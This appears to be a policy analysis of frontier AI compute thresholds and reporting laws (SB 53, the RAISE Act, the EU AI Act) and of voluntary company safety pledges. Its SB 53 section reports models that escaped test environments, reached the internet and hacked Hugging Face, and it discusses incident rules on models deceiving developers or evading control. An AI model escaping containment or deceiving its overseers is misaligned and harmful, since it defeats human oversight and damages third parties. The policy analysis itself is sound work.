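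Revoking an order ends the duty it imposed but does not necessarily excuse earlier violations. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court let the government prosecute a company for breaking an arms embargo that the president had since revoked, because the statute that set the penalties was still in force. By that reasoning, a developer that wilfully ignored the Commerce Department's survey in early 2024 could in theory face charges until early 2029. A developer that has reported nothing about its training runs since 20 January 2025 has not violated Biden's order, and no later president can make it liable retroactively.

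## Thresholds written into law in California, New York and the European Union

Trump's revocation of Biden's order had no effect on state or European law. The EU included a compute threshold in its 2024 AI Act, and California and New York passed statutes in 2025 that use Biden's figure of 10^26 operations. These laws require different information than Biden's order did, and none of it goes automatically to the federal government.

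### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

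Newsom then convened a group of experts to work out a different policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for legislators. Under the approach the group called "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government gets some means of checking. Wiener built SB 53 on that approach, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill, at the expense of safety and liability provisions.

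### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is over the threshold. Under Biden's order, its developer could have argued that neither run reached the threshold by itself.

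Companies that adapt someone else's model do not seem to be covered. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the definition, and a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model has not done so. A company that intends to use that much becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the training run.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, protect its weights and use outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction,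 commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Large developers must also follow their own frameworks, which companies used to write voluntarily. They can still weaken a framework, but they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller company's report needs little more than a contact address, the release date, the languages supported and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how far they involved outside evaluators.

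In California, large frontier developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers don't have to tell the state how much compute a model took, when a training run will start or where the computing clusters are.

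The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million a year. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't.

Only the legislature can change California's threshold, but from 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this.

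### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53, but the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is mostly the same as California's law. The original text defined covered companies partly by their spending on compute. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), amendments replaced this with a $500 million revenue test and lowered the penalties.

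Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

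The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident almost word for word. New York is stricter on some points. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. They must submit summaries of internal risks quarterly unless the state agrees to another schedule. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

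New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file that says who owns the company and whom officials can contact. The statements go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and the developers pay the office's costs. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

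More unusually, the office can make rules, including additional reporting requirements if they serve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use that power to ask for quarterly reports on training runs, much as BIS proposed in 2024. It cannot change the 10^26 threshold, but from 2028 it will publish a yearly report in which it may recommend changes to the law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk starting at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a model below that figure. A developer whose model is above it can contest the classification with evidence of the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). In California and New York, crossing 10^26 FLOP is enough to classify a model, whatever its capabilities.

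The EU has no revenue test. A developer's own fine-tuning counts towards the model's total training compute. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

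Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. Under the guidelines, they should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so the Commission may learn of a model months before anyone can use it. This notification duty is the closest rule still in force to Biden's reporting requirement. The Commission's AI Office can also ask for technical documentation, which must state how many operations the training took and how long it lasted.

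Developers of these models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Fines run up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can change the compute threshold by a "delegated act", a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

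| | Biden's order (2023) | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption |
| Fine-tuning | Unclear | The developer's own counts | The developer's own counts | The developer's own counts; other companies take on duties above a third of the original compute |
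| Revenue test | None | Most duties start above $500 million a year | Most duties start above $500 million a year | None |
| What developers publish | Nothing | Safety framework; a report with each release | Safety framework; a report with each release | Summary of training data |
| What they report | Training plans, security, red-team results, large clusters | Critical incidents; summaries of internal risks | Critical incidents; summaries of internal risks; ownership | Models over the threshold; serious incidents; documentation on request |
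| Who receives it | Commerce Department | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| How fast | As Commerce required | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Notice of a model in two weeks; incidents without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both, under the Defense Production Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
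| In effect | October 2023 to January 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Who can change the number | Secretary of Commerce | Legislature | Legislature | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object |

### Compliance and enforcement by December 2026

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential online portal that the agency has opened for incident reports and internal risk summaries. Outsiders cannot tell how much developers have used it. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies officials share with legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. But unlike the Biden administration, California is legally required to produce an anonymised summary of incidents each year, starting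 in 2027.

The published documents are easier to check. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic released a framework written for SB 53. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that California's attorney general had fined anyone under SB 53 or that the European Commission had fined a developer over a model above its threshold, and New York had no requirements to enforce yet.

The first well-known test of SB 53's incident reporting went badly. In late July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Pho found that state officials said OpenAI's incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

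Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 also defines a frontier model by the compute already used to train it, so it is unclear whether the definition covers models still in training.

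OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Wiener took the episode as evidence that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. He has a point, since that bill would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

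European law has a similar gap. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful whether a developer would have to report a model's escape during internal testing.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The escapes support that criticism, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed them to the public voluntarily, and a company that kept quiet would apparently have broken no reporting rule in California.

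Other states have copied this approach. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

### The moratorium and the order of December 2025

Republicans in Congress tried to stop state AI laws before California passed SB 53. Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, as part of the main tax and spending bill of 2025. That bill needed only a simple majority, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) reports that lawmakers also kept similar language out of the annual defence bill, and that the administration then acted without Congress.

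Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025. The text in the Federal Register cites the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" without naming a statute. The omission matters because the Constitution gives supremacy over state law only to its own text, federal laws made under it and treaties, not to a president's instructions to federal officials.

In 2005 George W. Bush tried something similar with a memorandum telling state courts to follow an International Court of Justice ruling about Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor the treaties had given Bush the power to make that ruling binding on the states. Trump was in a weaker position in one respect, since Congress had just declined twice to do what he wanted. The Court pointed out a similar refusal in *Youngstown*,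 the steel case, where Congress had considered giving the government a power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

One exception could matter for AI. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose the policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because the law conflicted with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries. The Senate had never approved those agreements as treaties. An international agreement on AI reporting might therefore displace part of SB 53 without a vote in Congress, although the December order is not such an agreement.

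### Lawsuits, grants and agency action

The order relies on powers federal officials already have. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), the possible grounds were that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. The state laws stay enforceable until a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen (2025) advised clients.

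The first two grounds are weak against SB 53. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A law about AI developers, many of them based in California, looks easier to defend. There is also no federal regulation of frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with, partly because Trump ended the effort to write one.

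A First Amendment claim would have better prospects. SB 53 makes companies publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk, which resemble the compelled opinions in *NetChoice v. Bonta* and *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to list "onerous" state AI laws, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). But a developer would have to be willing to sue, and most large developers had been publishing risk frameworks before the law required it.

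The administration's second means of pressure was federal funding. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that states on Commerce's list would lose any federal broadband grant money left after paying to build networks, and that agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other discretionary grants. The threat is small for California, whose entire broadband allocation was about $1.9 billion, compared with a yearly state budget of more than $300 billion. It is also legally doubtful. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised the condition.

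The order also assigned tasks to two independent agencies. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't regulate model outputs, so this would barely affect them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Trump was now asking for a new federal reporting requirement to displace the states' versions, eleven months after ending the previous one.

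An FCC standard could preempt state law only if Congress had given the FCC power over AI, which Congress probably hasn't done. Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order* points out that the FCC regulates telecommunications and, to a limited degree, "information services". A court had recently classified broadband internet access as an information service, and AI models are further from telecommunications than broadband is. Within eight days of the order, nearly two dozen state attorneys general wrote to the FCC urging it not to act.

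The administration started with Colorado, whose law against "algorithmic discrimination" is the only one the order names. Baker Botts had listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among other possible targets. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the Colorado law in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

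Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had joined the motion that led to the pause, so the order is weak evidence of who would have won. Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that the state had repealed the law by July, though a federal proposal that month still cited it.

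Colorado is an imperfect guide to what would happen to SB 53, because SB 53 does not concern race or sex and so gives the Justice Department no comparable equal-protection claim. The order also did not deter other states. Six months after it was issued, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than before, while Congress had stalled. SB 53 was still in force in November.

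### How these laws could still lose their effect

Congress, unlike the president, could override state AI laws. A draft House bill of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Such a clause could suspend much of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

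Both states also let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with that instead. If the federal rules later become weaker, the state must withdraw the designation, and its own reporting duty applies again. If this arrangement and a federal incident-reporting rule had both been in place in January 2025, a president could have removed the federal rule without ending the duty to report.

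California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A contract that forbade a developer to disclose test results for a particular model could therefore override part of the law without a vote in Congress or a published rule. This is a realistic possibility because federal agencies are large customers of AI companies, though a court would presumably read "strictly" narrowly. New York's amendment has no such clause.

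Industry pressure has so far mattered more than federal pressure. It helped defeat SB 1047, scale back SB 53 and replace most of the original RAISE Act. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes in New York to a conflict between technology companies and sponsors who wanted stronger guardrails. But companies won those concessions before the bills became final, and after the July escapes the best-known developer publicly asked for a stronger law.

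State politics can change enforcement without changing the law. In both California and New York, only the attorney general can bring a case, so one who lost interest could leave the law unenforced. In California, Cal OES answers to the governor, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, just as the first summary of incidents falls due.

Even full enforcement would not give national security officials the information that Biden's order did. Cal OES may but need not pass incident reports to the federal government, and it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. California's sharing clause does not mention the summaries of risks from internal use, which could be the most valuable reports to an intelligence agency tracking unreleased models. New York's clause covers both kinds of report but also leaves sharing to the state's discretion. Neither state collects training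 plans or cluster locations, which would give the federal government advance notice of new models.

The European Commission collects some of that information, but it has no duty to share it with American agencies, and its authority over American companies depends on their doing business in Europe. The AI Act applies to a developer anywhere that places a model on the EU market. A company that trained a model in Texas and used it only for its own research could stay outside the Act, however much compute it used. Companies are unlikely to give up European customers to avoid filing a notice, but some could release a model in the United States first and bring it to Europe months later.

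## Whether a fixed compute number stays useful

The compute thresholds in Californian, New York and European law can stay in force whoever is president. But they are fixed numbers, and the compute needed to give a model a particular ability keeps falling, so the rules can fail to cover the models lawmakers were worried about.

### The argument for training compute

Heim and Koessler made the standard case for compute thresholds in 2024. Models trained with more compute predict data better, following regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws, and better prediction usually brings more capabilities. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will therefore usually get a weaker model, unless it also changes its methods. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. Cloud providers can also check how much compute a developer used without learning its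 secrets.

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can estimate compute before they start training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, which may be too late if someone can steal the model.

Heim and Koessler wanted to use compute as a first filter, not to settle which safety measures a developer must take. Developers of models above the threshold would notify the government and test the models more closely, and the results would help decide what else was necessary. The filter can include some harmless models, but missing a dangerous one is worse because the government may then never examine it.

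### How many models are above the thresholds

A list by Epoch AI has 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 models might have reached that threshold. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of the 33, and the others came from Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, Aramco and the Chinese companies Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei. The list ends in about mid-2025, and nobody has published a complete count for late 2026.

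Only two models on the list had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in a slow scenario, 80 in a fast one) and more than 200 by 2030.

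Outsiders can't always tell whether a model exceeds a threshold. The list estimates the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its benchmark scores. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) assumes that OpenAI spent about $200 million on the main training run. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at $100 million, so the run would have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, well over the American threshold.

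The leading developers can now easily afford to cross the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a hundred times that $100 million.

### How a smaller training run can match a larger one

**Better methods.** Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* years. If it takes C₀ today, then after *t* years it takes

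C(t) = C₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a model that initially took 10^26 FLOP to train would take an eighth of that, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, three years later. A developer could then match a model that was once right at the 10^26 threshold and report nothing. The threshold would cover only models at least as capable as those that originally took 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The American threshold, set in October 2023, is roughly in this position if efficiency has only doubled each year.

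Most estimates have the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falling faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which it halved every 8.4 months. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI guessed that it was falling about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate.

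| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Compute needed after three years to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2× | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2.7× | 5 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 10^23 |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60× | 5 × 10^20 |

The rate in the last row can't plausibly hold for three years, because a single A100 chip could do the resulting amount of arithmetic in under three weeks.

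Some evidence also suggests that the thresholds erode more slowly than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from larger compute budgets, because some of the main inventions save more compute the more a developer uses. In its experiments, according to Epoch AI, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds for much larger models, a developer that stays below a fixed threshold gains less from new methods than the headline rates imply. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold.

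In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation usually cuts training compute by up to tenfold, which is enough to bring a student below 10^26 when its teacher took several times that.

**Reinforcement learning after pretraining.** This did the most to weaken the thresholds in 2025. The developer has a model attempt problems and adjusts its parameters to favour whatever worked. Epoch AI estimates that new techniques of this kind, which appeared around September 2024, let developers do about a tenth as much pretraining (the main run, in which a model learns to predict data) for the same performance. GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful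 tasks, such as coding and search. On the earlier trend it would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI found that most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so those models used less than roughly 6.3 × 10^25. If BIS had finished its reporting rule in 2024, the 10^26 threshold would have missed most of the leading models until at least September 2025. Their developers would have had to report only if they planned a larger run or acquired a big enough cluster. The EU's lower threshold would have covered most of these models.

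The gap has probably narrowed since then. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little added compute only while it was a small part of total training compute, and Epoch AI expected that total to start growing again within about a year.

A model can also use more computation on each answer, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold imposes any duty based on this kind of computation.

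### Whether the number should rise or fall

Belfield wrote that governments intended the 10^26 threshold to rise over time, so that it would cover only a few systems. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues instead that regulators must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

Whether a fixed compute number stays useful depends on what the rule is for. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a government that wants early notice of the most advanced models should raise the number as runs grow. If it wants to know about every model able to help make a biological weapon, it should lower the number as better methods reduce the compute needed to train such a model.

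Lowering the threshold works only temporarily. *The Closing Window* concedes that regulating by compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Well before that, the rule would require reports from universities and small start-ups. Early notice is a more realistic aim for a reporting rule, though it doesn't give officials much time. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

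### Loopholes in counting

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a threshold, and proposed a repair for each:

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | 14.4% more compute is enough for a statistically significant improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Saves up to 90% of training compute | Cover the student whenever its teacher is above the line, or lower the line tenfold for reused models |
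| Expanding a trained model with new, untrained parameters | Saves 20–76% | Lower the American line to 5 × 10^25 for such models, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious |
| Using more computation per answer | Replaces about a hundredfold of training compute | Convert the extra into equivalent training compute and add it |

California, New York and the EU have largely dealt with fine-tuning by counting the compute a developer itself uses for it. Distillation is harder to cover because a company could train a very large model, keep it private and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. In California, the private model would still make the company a frontier developer, which would have to report incidents and, if the company is large enough, risks from internal use. But a distilled model trained with less than 10^26 operations is apparently not a frontier model, so the company could release it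 without a transparency report.

Counting the compute used to run a model is the least practical fix. The amount needed to substitute for a given amount of training compute differs between tasks, and the amount used may depend on what each customer asks for, so a developer could no longer tell in advance whether the rule applied. Pistillo and Villalobos add that heavy computation on every answer may be too expensive for a mass-market product. The expense is less likely to deter someone who needs only one answer, such as a way into a particular computer network.

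Even the compute count for an ordinary training run is open to dispute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could omit much of their work if repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a project didn't count. It proposes counting all the compute a project uses, except for work done purely to make society safer and the compute behind existing open resources. Excluding open resources conflicts with the proposed fix for distillation, since a company could download a large open model and use it as a teacher without counting the compute used to train it.

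### Triggers based on developers and capabilities

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper.

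A reporting rule based on a company's research spending would have covered OpenAI in 2025 however little compute GPT-5 took, since Epoch AI puts the company's spending on research computing that year at about $9 billion. Such a rule is also better suited to dangers that have little to do with the size of any one model, such as a stolen algorithm, a disloyal employee or dozens of small models working together. Covered companies could report at regular intervals, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

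A company might split up to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one. They have no good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many developers well behind the frontier. A dollar threshold also goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so it might have fallen below a $1 billion threshold that year. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending that much on compute about every nine days.

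Revenue is a worse test than spending because a well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it sells anything. California and New York impose most of their duties only on developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test, so a developer can avoid those duties by staying below either threshold. Applying the duties to developers that meet either test would close that gap, but it would also cover companies that pose little risk, including large businesses with small models, unless the revenue test were replaced by a test of AI spending.

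Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments want to know, and the June 2026 executive order provides for a classified test of cyber skills. But the results arrive late, and experts disagree about how to measure many of the dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under regulation.

Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in method. Heim and Koessler considered it a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. Estimates of yearly improvement range from twofold to fiftyfold, so developers and regulators would argue over which models were covered.

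The best approach is probably to require developers to notify regulators when they cross either a compute or a spending threshold, and to use capability tests to decide what happens next. Regulators would also need to be able to designate models that fall below both thresholds, as the European Commission already can.

### A fixed number or an adjustable one

Putting the threshold in a statute prevents a hostile administration from removing it, but also prevents a friendly one from correcting it. California chose this deliberately. According to a State Assembly analysis, lawmakers answered opponents of SB 53 partly by removing the attorney general's power to make adjustments by regulation. The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and it took public comments for its first report until 1 June 2026. Its recommendations must follow any federal definition to the extent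 that it fits the purposes of the state's law, so a very high federal threshold could become an argument for raising California's.

An agency that can update the threshold can also raise it until the rule covers nobody. In July 2026, a tenfold increase to 10^27 would have exempted even Grok 4, which had the largest training run then known to Epoch AI. The agency would have to justify the increase under *State Farm*, but it could easily find respectable reasons. It could point to the growing number of covered models and argue that the threshold was always supposed to stay near the frontier. FinCEN had a harder case to make when it exempted 99.9% of companies from ownership reporting.

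A legislature could let the agency lower the compute threshold or designate extra models, but keep for itself the power to raise the threshold. That would have let a regulator respond to the efficient models of 2025 and prevented a later one from raising the threshold so high that the rule covered few or no models. Without further legislation, however, coverage could only grow, and a rule that covers hundreds of models will have more companies lobbying against it.

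The statute could instead fix a ratio, such as a tenth of the largest training run reported so far, and leave the agency only to publish the resulting threshold each year. In Epoch AI's median projection, developers release about 11 notable models in 2030 that use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, while 235 models in total have passed 10^26 FLOP by then. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the current American one. But one company could raise the threshold for everyone, since a single run of 10^28 FLOP would move it to 10^27, more than the compute used to train Grok 4.

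## Company pledges from 2023 to 2026 and how well they were kept

AI companies made a series of voluntary pledges while governments argued over compute thresholds. The first came in July 2023, three months before Biden's AI order. Trump's revocation of that order did not affect the pledges, but companies could still break or withdraw them, and outsiders have had trouble finding out which ones the companies kept.

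### The White House and Seoul commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first set at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, all 16 promised to:

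1. red-team their models, internally and with outsiders, for risks such as weapons, hacking and loss of control
2. share information about dangers with governments and other companies
3. protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff
4. reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests
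7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. support work on problems such as cancer and climate change

The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Neither version set a compute threshold, so there was no number to go out of date, but they also didn't explain how to measure a model's power. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

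The next set of pledges came out of a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed there and four joined later. They included xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, as well as most of the large American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, setting its own threshold for when a severe risk becomes intolerable and explaining how it would stay below that threshold. Each also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

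*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that twelve companies had frameworks of this kind by early 2026. So at least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had published nothing comparable a year after the deadline. Some of the others were late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

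### Agreements to let the government test models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in August 2024, when they agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with its successor, CAISI, in May 2026. *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord*, a blog post on the May agreements, describes them as focused on catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

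CAISI can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it has no power to stop a release, so *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026) goes too far when it also calls CAISI a "federal gatekeeper". The voluntary pre-release review in Trump's June 2026 order carries no power to stop a release either. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares that review with Biden's mandate.

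### The Accord and the Paris Call

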